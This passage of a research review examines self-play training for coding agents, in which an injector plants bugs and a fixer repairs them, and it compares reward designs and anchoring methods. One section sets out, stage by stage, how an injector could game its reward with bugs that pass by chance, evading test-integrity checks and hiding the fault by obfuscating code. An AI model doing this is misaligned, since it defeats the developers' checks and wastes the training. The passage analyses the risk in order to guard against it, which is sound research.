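Wei and colleagues tested their fixer on two benchmarks of real software problems. After 150 training steps, it resolved 10.4 percentage points more of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points more of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about five times the team's reported standard error. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, whereas the fixer had trained only on changes to tests, so some of what it learned carried over to problems described in a different form.

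The team also trained the same model on issues and tests that people had written or selected, using the same repositories and training settings. The self-play model scored higher than this version on both benchmarks throughout training. When the team tried to scale further, training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish, so it is unknown how long the improvement would have continued.

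Other teams got smaller gains when they ran the method on different models. Results in *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) imply a gain of 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified for a 9B model, and a reimplementation by Liang and colleagues gained 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The gain depends on the model and the training setup.

### New bugs, old bugs and better prompts

To see whether the injector had to keep injecting bugs, Wei and colleagues trained a fixer only on valid bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, after removing duplicates and bugs that the fixer couldn't repair. This fixer did worse than the one trained in live self-play.

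The researchers attribute the difference partly to the changing supply of bugs. They also argue that planting bugs is useful practice, because the model has to find the right tests and understand what the code does. But a model trained only to plant bugs became worse at resolving issues, so this practice isn't enough alone. It may still help a model that is also learning to fix bugs.

The comparison can't separate the effect of new bugs from the effect of practice at planting them, since the fixer with the saved bugs got neither. A frozen injector that kept writing new bugs would be a better control. Yang and colleagues ran that kind of comparison with a critic, which became much worse in its second round against a frozen injector.

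The instructions for planting bugs mattered too. Wei and colleagues compared three prompts:

- a basic prompt that simply asked for bugs
- a prompt that asked the injector to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable
- a random choice between the removal prompt and one that asked it to undo past changes to the project, such as bug fixes.

The basic prompt worked worst because the injector ended up making superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the fixer learned little from them. Removing code worked better, and combining removal with undoing past changes worked best. Undoing a real bug fix can bring back a bug that a person once wrote, so it may produce more realistic bugs than inventing them.

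The basic prompt's failure is surprising given the reward. If the fixer repaired these one-line bugs every time, each one lowered the injector's reward by 0.8, and the injector should have learned to plant harder ones. Either it couldn't learn this from the reward in the time available, or the bugs were harder to repair than they looked.

### Removing the fix rate from the reward

Wei and colleagues tested the difficulty target most directly by giving the injector +1 for any bug that passed the validity checks and −1 for any that didn't, regardless of how often the fixer succeeded. The original reward had only a "slight and largely negligible advantage" over this one. If the target were driving the curriculum, removing it should have made the fixer noticeably worse.

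The researchers suspect that the fix rate is too noisy and gives the injector too little information, since it is a single number that doesn't show what made a bug hard. The reward formula supports the point about noise. A bug at the 26% target has an expected reward of 0.37, but the standard deviation over repeated sets of eight attempts is about 0.44. A bug with a 40% fix rate has an expected reward only 0.12 lower. The injector would need to see many bugs to learn which kind earns more reward, and 150 training steps may not have been enough.

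But the signal might have been unnecessary rather than too weak. The injector and fixer share their weights, so the injector changed as the fixer learned, whatever reward it received. Wei and colleagues point out that it could still produce a changing curriculum without any feedback on difficulty. The experiment therefore compares two improving injectors, and its result doesn't show that a frozen one would do as well.

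The prompt and the validity checks also kept bugs from becoming too easy. The injector had to change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of tests fail, and every changed file had to contribute to the bug. Rewarding validity alone would normally encourage the injector to plant the simplest bugs it could, but these rules limited how simple the bugs could be. Second-order bugs also changed as the fixer changed, because they came from its recent failures.

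Bugs that were too easy or too hard may also have done little harm. A bug that produces a silent group wastes computation but doesn't teach the fixer anything wrong. Wei and colleagues note that real issues also vary in difficulty, and that issues outside the useful range make training less efficient without harming it. An injector that already planted many bugs of moderate difficulty would have gained little from a better target.

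Measuring the bugs' fix rates in both runs would help decide between these explanations. If the reward moved the fix rates towards 26% and the fixer still didn't benefit, the target would be of little use. If the rates were the same in both runs, the injector never learned to follow the target, and the experiment wouldn't show whether following it helps. The paper doesn't report these rates or test the injector against a frozen fixer, so it's also unclear whether the planted bugs became harder during training.

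### Where difficulty feedback has helped

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between rewards. Their model writes questions based on documents, then tries to answer them without seeing the documents. They trained a 4B model with each of four rewards for writing questions and averaged its scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Reward for a question | Average score |
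|---|---|
| One minus the success rate, after Zhao and colleagues | 40.7 |
| The same amount for any question solved sometimes but not always | 41.4 |
| Highest when half the answers agree, after Huang and colleagues | 43.6 |
| Highest when half the answers are correct, falling off smoothly | 44.9 |

The three lower averages don't quite match the separate mathematics and reasoning scores, which suggest a spread of about 3 points instead of 4, but the order is the same either way.

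The two rewards that clearly favoured an even split did best. The reward in the second row also has its highest expected value at a success rate of 50%, but with eight attempts this value barely changes between 30% and 70%. Its poor result suggests that a reward needs to distinguish clearly between tasks as well as have a sensible target. This fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that their injector got too weak a signal, although results from a single small model are limited evidence.

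Liu and colleagues also ran the frozen-opponent tests that are missing for Self-play SWE-RL. As training continued, the questions became harder for a frozen solver, whose success rate fell from 55% to 35%. The solver being trained improved from 55% to 85% on questions from a frozen question-writer. Both sides can therefore improve under a reward that targets a 50% success rate, at least for questions. Planting bugs in a large repository takes many more steps than writing a question, so it may be harder for the injector to learn which of its choices affected the fix rate.

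Two other experiments compared a trained task-setter with an untrained one. Zhao and colleagues found that the average score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4 when they did not train the model to set puzzles. As in Self-play SWE-RL, the same model set and solved the tasks, so the untrained task-setter still changed as the solver learned. Huang and colleagues used separate models, so their untrained task-setter did not change. Training it raised the solver's average on mathematics tests from 45.0 to 49.9 for a 4B model and from 52.1 to 53.7 for an 8B model.

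Shared weights could explain why feedback mattered less in the first case, but much of the larger gain may have come from more varied questions rather than better-chosen difficulty. Huang and colleagues' task-setter also learned to avoid repetitive questions. When they removed the penalty for repetition from the 4B run, the average fell to 45.8, close to the result with no training.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the fix rate with a more informative signal. They calculate how training on a planted bug would change the fixer's weights and compare this with the change from training on a set of trusted repair tasks. The injector gets more reward when the two changes point in more similar directions. A bug of perfect difficulty can therefore bring the injector little reward if it teaches the fixer something irrelevant to those tasks.

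After three rounds, their 9B model had gained 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 4.4 for their run of Self-play SWE-RL. But their method differed in more than the reward. A larger model also summarized the fixer's past successes and failures, and the injector used these summaries to choose what to break. It also needs trusted tasks from outside the game, which Self-play SWE-RL was meant to do without.

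## How a strong enough injector could stop teaching

Wei and colleagues' fixer improved over 150 training steps, but they argue in an appendix that the game would stop working if the injector became good enough. In go or chess, a program can only win more often by playing better, so self-play keeps making both sides stronger. In the bug game, the injector gets the most reward when the fixer succeeds at a certain rate, and it could produce that rate without teaching the fixer anything useful.

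### A bug that passes by chance

If the injector could build tasks that pass at the target rate, about a quarter of the time, whatever the fixer does, it would earn the highest expected reward for every bug regardless of what the fixer learned.

Wei and colleagues describe how to build such a task in four stages, each getting around a rule that would block the previous stage.

1. If the injector can edit the tests, it adds one that draws a random number and passes a quarter of the time.
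2. If tests must be deterministic, the injector replaces the random draw with a number calculated from the text of the submitted code. The same repair always gets the same result, but eight different repairs get eight effectively random results.
3. If the original code must pass, the injector adds an exception for it.
4. If the injector can't touch the tests, it hides the random failure in the program itself and makes the whole codebase unreadable, so the fixer can't find the failure and remove it.

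In the last stage, the fixer's best response is to do nothing, because it could make the program worse by editing code it doesn't understand. Wei and colleagues therefore concede that the strategy isn't strictly dominant, meaning that how well it works depends on what the fixer does.

On such a bug, the algorithm would push the fixer towards whatever it happened to write in the lucky attempts, and over many groups these pushes would cancel out. Few groups of attempts would be silent, so a developer who tracked only the share of silent groups would mistake the bug for ideal training material.

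A difficulty target doesn't prevent this. It rules out bugs that nobody can fix, but the injector's reward still depends only on how many attempts succeed, so two lucky repairs count the same as two skilful ones. Moving the target from a quarter to a half would only change the chance of a lucky repair that the injector builds into the bug.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study a simpler case in which an adversary chooses mazes for an agent to practise on. The adversary's reward is the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score. Two of the mazes look identical to the agent but require opposite choices, so it can only guess, and its regret stays at 1.0 however long it trains. In the other mazes regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the two identical-looking mazes, although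 the agent could still learn from the others. Beukman and colleagues also observed this stagnation in experiments. Their remedy is to keep the agent's behaviour fixed on mazes where its regret can no longer fall and have a new adversary choose from the rest.

### Tunnel vision

An injector with less freedom could still control difficulty by adjusting a single parameter. Wei and colleagues call this tunnel vision and give the example of long multiplication. If the solver improves, the task-setter makes the numbers longer until the success rate is back on target. In software, the injector could keep planting one type of bug in increasingly confusing code.

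The injector could also chain several bugs together and require the fixer to repair them all. If the fixer repairs each bug 70% of the time, independently of the others, it repairs a whole chain of four 24% of the time. Once it repairs each bug 90% of the time, a chain of thirteen brings the rate for the whole chain back to 25%.

The fixer learns something from these tasks at first, unlike in the random failure. But it practises only one narrow skill, and it can't keep improving at that skill forever. The difficulty stays on target throughout, because the target doesn't depend on how varied the tasks are.

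### What the injector would need

An injector needs a lot of freedom to produce the random failure. The injector in Self-play SWE-RL can run commands and rewrite files, although the system's safeguards block some methods. The system restores the original tests, which undoes any edits to them. An unreadable file that still works would count as padding, so the injector would have to put part of the fault in every file it scrambled. But it also writes the script that runs the tests, which may give it a way around these safeguards. Chen and colleagues' injector has far less freedom, because it can only rewrite one step of a maths solution.

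*Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests that such checks matter more than the reward. In its experiments, one model wrote short programs and another predicted their output. Removing the check on proposed tasks caused irreversible collapse whatever the reward.

Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent injector might not design these strategies if it didn't know what game it was playing. But reinforcement learning could find them by accident. Some real repositories contain flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, and an injector that happened to use one could get a high reward without knowing why. Tunnel vision needs even less awareness, since the injector only has to repeat what has worked.

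Finally, the injector needs enough training to learn what earns a high reward. In 150 steps, Wei and colleagues' injector gained almost nothing from feedback on the fix rate, so it was probably far from exploiting its reward. Longer runs in other systems have come closer to exploiting theirs.

### The nearest observed cases

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 7B model to write mathematical problems and another to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They aimed to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each unproved target, the problem-setter wrote a related but easier problem. Its reward was higher for problems the solver rarely solved, and zero for those the solver never solved or that were among the easiest 30%. A frozen copy of the model, called the Guide, also scored each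 problem for relevance and clarity.

Without the Guide's score, the problem-setter eventually collapsed to writing long, convoluted statements joined by "or". These made up over 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver got more usable training problems than before but proved fewer targets. The fitted curves level off at 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it.

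That gap is small, since refitting the curves on part of the data moved the estimates by about 1.1 points. The problem-setter without the Guide also did better than a frozen one, whose problems the solver soon mastered, so some tunnel vision did less harm than not training the problem-setter at all. But when Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the target theorems, the problem-setter produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This result is the closest match to the prediction that difficulty can stay on target while useful learning stops.

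Huang and colleagues' R-Zero may show a similar failure. *R-Diverse* (2026) ran it for five rounds on a 4B model, and its average on mathematics tests fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. *R-Diverse* attributes the drop to problems that looked different but exercised the same skills. A version that penalized both this repetition and the reuse of earlier problems kept improving and reached 52.6. R-Zero's answer labels also become less accurate over the rounds, so repetition may not be the only cause.

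### Limited self-play and other remedies

Wei and colleagues propose three mitigations:

- Base the injector's tasks on large and varied real data, such as many code repositories.
- Keep the injector close to its original, instruction-following behaviour, and stop before it reaches tunnel vision.
- Don't use self-play to improve a model's natural language unless it keeps training on current human language, because the two roles could drift into a private shorthand that works only in the game.

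They therefore recommend limited self-play. A model can already invent varied challenges before it learns to exploit the reward, and limited self-play still lets it learn to pass the validity checks and roughly judge difficulty. This seriously restricts a method meant to lead to superintelligent software agents. If the injector must not get too good at maximizing its reward, much of the fixer's progress has to come from the supply of real code.

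Another approach is to reward the injector for what the other model learns. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward a problem-setter when practice on its problems improves a student's results on a separate set of hard problems. A random failure would earn no reward on average, because practising on it wouldn't help.

Measuring this improvement takes a lot of compute. When *CompassPlay* (2026) reimplemented the method, each step required 16 small training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. CompassPlay's own method ran 200 steps in 95 GPU-hours. Much like Xiao and colleagues' method, it estimates a task's value by comparison with trusted reference problems. With 32 maths problems as the reference, it beat a reward based on difficulty by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on maths tests.

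But this reward could also be exploited. In a theorem-proving version, the problem-setter could see its reference theorem and learned to copy it. By iteration 75, 96% of the problems eligible for reward were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score suppressed the copying.

A developer could also look for fake difficulty directly by saving old bugs and giving them to later fixers. The fix rate should rise on bugs that teach a general skill but stay the same on bugs that fixers fail at random. This wouldn't catch tunnel vision, because the fixer does get better at those bugs, so the developer would also need to test it on other kinds of bug.

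### Errors that nobody can locate

The random failure survives because the fixer can't find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a similar problem in debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge rewards the winner. They tested debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that the opponent knew must exist but couldn't locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

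If a very large number *N* is the product of two secret primes, quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Someone could argue that *N* is prime by dividing the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into ten ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find out which. A critic could therefore confidently reject the argument without being able to point to the error.

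Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why the argument is suspicious. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. A debater defending a false claim can build one by picking a relevant statement that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserting both that the statement is true and that it implies the claim. In formal logic, exactly one of these assertions is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. Defending each assertion in the same way gives four, and after ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

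Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who checks a few steps will usually see only correct ones, whether or not the argument has a flaw. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that debate can only verify arguments short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

An injector that writes whole solutions, like Kirchner and colleagues', could in principle learn to do the same. The validity check only requires that the final answer be wrong, so the injector wouldn't have to locate its error.

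### Judging an argument without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. This repeats until a human judges the last subclaim. The prover gains from an error in the estimator's probabilities only if it correctly predicts whether they are too high or too low, and it gains more from larger errors.

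In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can be certain that *N* has a factor while giving each range a 10% chance of containing it. The prover can't tell which range contains the factor, so whichever one it picks, the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten smaller ones, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator has rejected the argument without finding the flaw.

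Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even when the argument is obfuscated. For an honest prover to win, however, two assumptions must hold: the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument is stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where a small *ρ* means a stable argument.

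If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning that majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* = 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has *ρ* = 100, because the errors could be spread so that only one step fails at a time. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than to the step-by-step mathematics in most critic experiments. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check. They corrected their definition of stability in a July 2026 revision, after finding an error in the main theorem.

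The computation that the protocol's estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates. The proof constructs the estimator using correct answers that nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. Irving, one of the protocol's designers, has written that experiments since 2020 were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so their results are weak evidence that the problem is rare.

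### Three meanings of uncatchable

A catch rate of zero can have several causes, and a curriculum can repair only one of them.

| Who can't catch the error | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| This critic, with its current training | A new trick from the latest injector | Easier versions of the error, or labelled examples |
| Any critic of this size | A check that takes more calculation than the model can do | A larger critic, more time to reason, or tools |
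| Any efficient critic | A false statement about the factors of *N* | Requiring work in a form that a critic can check |

The exploits that Kirchner and colleagues' next critic learned to resist are an example of the first case, and the training breakdown with their smallest critic may be an example of the second.

The injector's reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a developer can partly tell them apart by training a fresh critic on labelled examples of the error, and then a larger one if that fails. No such test can prove that an error is beyond every efficient critic. Even the difficulty of factoring large numbers is an unproved assumption.

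If errors of this last kind enter the training data anyway, the critic can't learn to find them and can only learn to treat all similar-looking work as suspect, including correct work. Prover-estimator debate has the same drawback, because it rejects correct arguments that the prover can't put in a stable form.

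## Harder bugs that stop resembling real ones

Distribution drift has already happened, while bugs that pass by chance are still hypothetical. Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026) observed drift when they trained an injector to plant bugs of medium difficulty in short Python programs. To counter it, they developed Anchored Self-Play, which uses a small collection of reference bugs to keep training close to mistakes worth practising on.

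### A reward for medium difficulty

One 7B model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, plays both roles. As the injector, it gets a task description and a correct solution and writes four flawed versions. The prompt asks for one or a few subtle bugs, but the injector can change any line it likes. As the fixer, the model tries to repair each valid bug four times. The injector's reward is:

- −1 if the bug is invalid
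- −0.2 if the fixer succeeds in all of its attempts or in none
- 1 if the fix rate is in a band from 25% to 75%.

With four attempts, a bug earns the full reward whether the fixer repairs it once, twice or three times. If the fixer has a true chance *p* of repairing a valid bug, the expected reward is

1 − 1.2(*p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴).

This is highest, at 0.85, when *p* = 50%. It falls to 0.62 at 25% or 75%, and to 0.21 at 10% or 90%. The difficulty target is therefore 50%, compared with 37% for Wei and colleagues' reward with the same number of attempts.

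A reward that is flat across the band gives the injector little guidance once it has learned to write bugs that land there. If all four bugs for a task land in the band, they get the same reward, and GRPO does not favour any of them. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of rewards for writing questions, a similar flat reward did clearly worse than rewards that peaked at an even split.

### One task, four bugs

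To see which bugs the fixer could repair, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench. Each task comes with four flawed programs. The description and the unit tests stay the same, and only the source of the bug changes:

- **Human:** annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution.
- **Human-edited:** GPT-5 mini tried the task and failed, and annotators then edited its program.
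- **Qwen-7B:** Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct tried the task and failed.
- **gpt-oss-20b:** this model also tried the task and failed.

In one task, the program must sum each row of a table, analyse the totals and plot the result. The human-edited bug changes settings in the analysis and the plot, while both models' programs sum the columns instead. Across the benchmark, human-edited bugs were more often logic errors. Qwen-7B tended to misuse data types and library functions, and gpt-oss-20b tended to fail to handle special cases.

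The human bugs are planted too, much like those CriticGPT's contractors wrote. Only the two sets of failed attempts by models contain purely accidental mistakes. The human bugs are also far easier to repair, probably because the rest of the program is correct. A model's failed attempt may come from misunderstanding the task, so repairing it can mean solving the task from scratch.

### Better at the game, worse elsewhere

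The frozen-opponent tests did not detect the drift, because each player kept improving against a fixed copy of the other. A developer who ran only these tests would have seen good reason to continue.

On BugSourceBench, the decline after the early gains was clearest on the human and human-edited bugs. The table gives the share of bugs repaired in the main comparison.

| Training | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
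|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Frozen injector | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Ordinary self-play still beats the untrained model on every source here, so the later decline had not erased the early gains. But in an appendix, a model trained by ordinary self-play repaired only 31.7% of the human bugs, little more than half the untrained model's rate. That run may have been longer, or self-play without anchoring may vary a lot between runs. Either way, the size of the drift is much less certain than its existence.

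Training with an injector that kept learning was also only slightly better than training with a frozen one, by 1.2 points on average. When Choi and colleagues started from a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it was slightly worse, at 21.6% against 22.3%. These comparisons are a little unfair to self-play, because the fixer with the frozen injector also trained on reference bugs. Even so, a curriculum that gets harder on schedule helped little by itself.

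### Why unit tests allow this

The injector's reward depends only on the unit tests and the fix rate, so a careless mistake and a bizarre one earn the same if the fixer repairs them equally often.

The difficulty target may encourage drift. Once the fixer repairs a common kind of bug every time, the injector loses reward for planting it. The injector then has to find something else, and any odd change that the fixer repairs about half the time meets the target. The fixer trains on these odd bugs and may lose some of its skill with ordinary ones. Unlike tunnel vision, this can happen even when the bugs are varied.

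Choi and colleagues also checked whether sharing weights between the injector and fixer caused the drift, since learning to write strange bugs could make the model worse at repairing normal ones. With separate models, ordinary self-play repaired 19.6% of bugs on average, compared with 20.9% in the matching run with shared weights. Separating the models did not prevent the drift, which supports the view that the reward causes it.

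### Anchoring both players

Anchored Self-Play changes the training of both players. It draws on reference bugs from all four sources, taken from tasks outside the test set.

The injector gets a bonus for bugs that resemble the reference bugs. A separate, frozen model converts the difference between the correct and flawed programs into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar edits. The system compares each new bug with its five nearest reference bugs and measures the result against a running average. The bonus has a weight of only 0.2, but it may matter more than that suggests, because it is the only thing that distinguishes the injector's four bugs when they all fall inside the difficulty band.

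The system sometimes gives the fixer a reference bug instead of the injector's bug. The injector doesn't learn from these cases, because it didn't write the bug. When Choi and colleagues let it learn from them, the average fix rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

| Added to self-play | Average fix rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.1% |
| Reference bugs for the fixer | 29.5% |
| Similarity bonus for the injector | 30.9% |
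| Both | 36.1% |

The two changes add 0.4 and 1.8 points separately but 7.0 together. Each average covers 508 bugs and has a standard error of roughly two points, so the separate gains could be chance, but the combined gain probably isn't. Choi and colleagues think the changes address different problems. The bonus steers the injector towards familiar kinds of bug, while the reference bugs keep the fixer in practice as the injector changes.

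The reference bugs seem to be useful mainly when combined with an injector that keeps producing new bugs like them. The fixer with a frozen injector had access to the reference bugs but reached only 27.9%. Another version, which learned by imitating correct solutions for bugs from all four sources, averaged about 21%, worse than no training at all.

The advantage over ordinary self-play also persisted when the setup changed. It was 8.9 points with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B as the starting model and about 15 points with separate models for the two roles. Replacing the embedding model with CodeBERT, an older one, gave an almost identical average of 36.4%.

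The bonus made the injector's bugs more similar to the reference bugs. But Choi and colleagues found that the anchored fixer still did better on tasks where the two methods' injectors had produced bugs equally similar to the reference bugs. Higher similarity therefore explains only part of the anchored fixer's advantage.

### The choice of reference bugs

In the final results, anchoring helped mostly on the models' own mistakes. Compared with ordinary self-play, it added 12.6 points on Qwen-7B's bugs and 8.7 on gpt-oss-20b's. Its smallest gain was 1.3 points, or about two bugs out of 127, on the human bugs, one of the two sources where the drift was clearest. The conference abstract gives a gain of 3.4 points on human-authored bugs, which matches the average for the human and human-edited sets.

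Changing the reference set changed what the fixer became good at.

| Reference bugs | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Models only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

The averages for the first two rows are recalculated from the four columns because the paper's averages for them appear to be swapped. Training on human reference bugs gave the best result on human bugs, and training on the full mixture gave the best results on the models' mistakes. But training on the models' mistakes alone gave better results on human-edited bugs than either of the other sets, and did as well as the full mixture on human bugs.

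As few as 50 reference bugs improved the average, and larger sets improved it further, mostly on the models' mistakes. Fifty labelled bugs take little effort to collect, so the method is practical even where real examples are scarce.

All of these tests use the same four sources as the reference set, so they don't measure whether anchoring helps with bugs from other sources. Anchoring helped less on DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, where Anchored Self-Play repaired 60.3% and ordinary self-play 58.7%. When Choi and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of DebugBench, the gap widened to 7.6 points. Anchoring seems to work best when the developer already has examples of the bugs that the fixer will face.

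The fixer's results with larger models are more encouraging. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which supplied no reference bugs, solved 29.5% of tasks by itself. Two rounds of repair by the small fixer raised this to 43.3% with anchoring and 37.8% with ordinary self-play. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same two rounds gave 44.9% with anchoring and 37.8% with ordinary self-play. But after only one round on DeepSeek's programs, anchoring led by less than a percentage point.

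### Harder questions that are only longer

A similar remedy has helped in R-Zero, Huang and colleagues' question-writing game. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small set of human-written questions to the game. The question-writer gets up to five of them as examples before it writes a new one. The solver trains on a mixture of human-written and generated questions of medium difficulty.

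Without the human examples, the questions became less varied during the first 50 steps and then much longer. They also became harder for a frozen model to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their length. With the examples, the questions became harder while staying about the same length. A frozen-opponent test therefore gave a similar result in both cases, although only the curriculum with examples was getting harder in a useful way.

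An 8B model trained with R-Zero averaged 53.7 over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The average was 55.1 when training included about 2,300 human questions, and 56.7 with five times as many. Yu and colleagues didn't test the two uses of human questions separately, so their results can't confirm that both players need anchoring.

### Limiting the injector to a list of edits

An older way to keep bugs realistic is to limit the injector to a short list of edit types. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) did this with BugLab, the system they built in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*. Its injector can use the wrong variable, swap two function arguments, change an operator (such as < to >), or change a common constant such as 0 or True. Even a short function can allow dozens of these edits.

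BugLab's other model is a critic as well as a fixer. It gets a function that may or may not contain a bug, and has to point to the bug and choose the right repair, or else report that there is none. The two models share one objective:

max over *S* of min over *D* of E[*L*(*D*, *S*(*x*))]

Here *x* is a correct function, *S* is the injector, *D* is the critic, and *L* is the critic's loss, which is high when the critic fails to find and undo the edit. The critic is trained to minimize the average loss and the injector to maximize it. Ideally the critic would train on the hardest edit to every function, but trying every edit would take too long, so the injector learns to predict which ones will be hard.

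The injector makes five edits to each function. The critic trains on the results and the original, and the injector then learns to imitate the edit that gave the critic the highest loss. This objective doesn't favour medium difficulty, but the list of edits limits how hard a bug can get. Over six days of training, a frozen critic's success on the injector's bugs fell only from 64.2% to 60.5%.

Allamanis and colleagues compared the trained injector with one that chose edits at random, using two kinds of neural network. They tested the critics on randomly planted bugs, on 2,374 real bugs from the history of Python packages, and on the corrected versions of those bugs.

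| | Graph network, random edits | Graph network, trained injector | Transformer, random edits | Transformer, trained injector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bugs found and repaired | 69.4% | 69.6% | 63.9% | 64.0% |
| Real bugs found and repaired | 21.2% | 24.2% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| Corrected code accepted | 47.5% | 32.9% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

The trained injector made almost no difference on random bugs but helped on real ones, which is the opposite of what drift would produce. The critic also raised many more false alarms, but a measure that accounts for both detections and false alarms still improved, so the gain did not come only from reporting bugs more often. However, the real bugs all belong to the types on BugLab's list because the researchers used that list to find them.

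Even within the list, the injector's choices moved away from real mistakes. Swapped arguments made up 24% of its bugs, compared with 12% of the real ones and 8% of the random ones. Wrong comparison operators made up 7% of its bugs, compared with 17% of the real ones. Allamanis and colleagues concluded that the injector's bugs were hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

BugLab also doesn't run tests, so some of the edits it labels as bugs don't break the code. Python's `find` method returns −1 if the text it searches for is missing and never returns anything lower, so changing "equal to −1" to "at most −1" has no effect. The critic still learns to treat that edit as an error. When the researchers ran their best critic on popular Python packages and examined 1,000 of its warnings, only 19 pointed to real bugs.

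*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) later reported results less favourable to the trained injector, using real code in which correct functions far outnumber faulty ones. For wrong variables, the critic trained with BugLab flagged 50.6% of the faulty functions, while one trained on random edits flagged 36.3%. But when the critics also had to locate the bug, the rates were 15.5% and 15.8%. Wrong operators showed the same pattern, so in most of the extra detections the critic had not found the actual bug.

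Choi and colleagues tried limited edits with their own language model. The injector could only choose from a short list of small changes to the program's structure, and tests confirmed that the result was broken. The fixer averaged about 23%, below the untrained model's 25.8%. It improved slightly on the human bugs, which are also small edits to correct code, but got worse on all the other sources. A short list of edits rules out bizarre bugs, but it also rules out most of the mistakes language models make.

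### Saving the real bugs for last

He and colleagues found that even random edits of the right type are a poor match for real bugs. For wrong-variable bugs, a critic that was nearly perfect on planted bugs had 56 points lower recall (the share of bugs found) on real ones.

Their solution was to train in two phases, first on a large set of planted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones among a much larger number of correct functions. The table shows the share of the critic's warnings that were correct (precision) and the share of faulty functions it flagged (recall).

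| Training | Wrong variable, precision | Wrong variable, recall | Wrong operator, precision | Wrong operator, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Planted bugs, then real ones | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

Mixing everything together did little because the planted bugs far outnumbered the real ones. The same imbalance may explain why adding reference bugs to the fixer's training had little effect on its own in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Part of the gain from the second phase came from the many correct functions it included. When He and colleagues used planted bugs instead of real ones in the second phase, precision for wrong variables still reached 35.6%, but recall fell to 6.3%.

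Choi and colleagues' fixer never sees correct programs, so their results can't show whether anchoring would reduce false alarms in a critic. A developer training a critic could anchor the game while it runs, then finish training on real errors and plenty of correct work.

### Keeping the accidents

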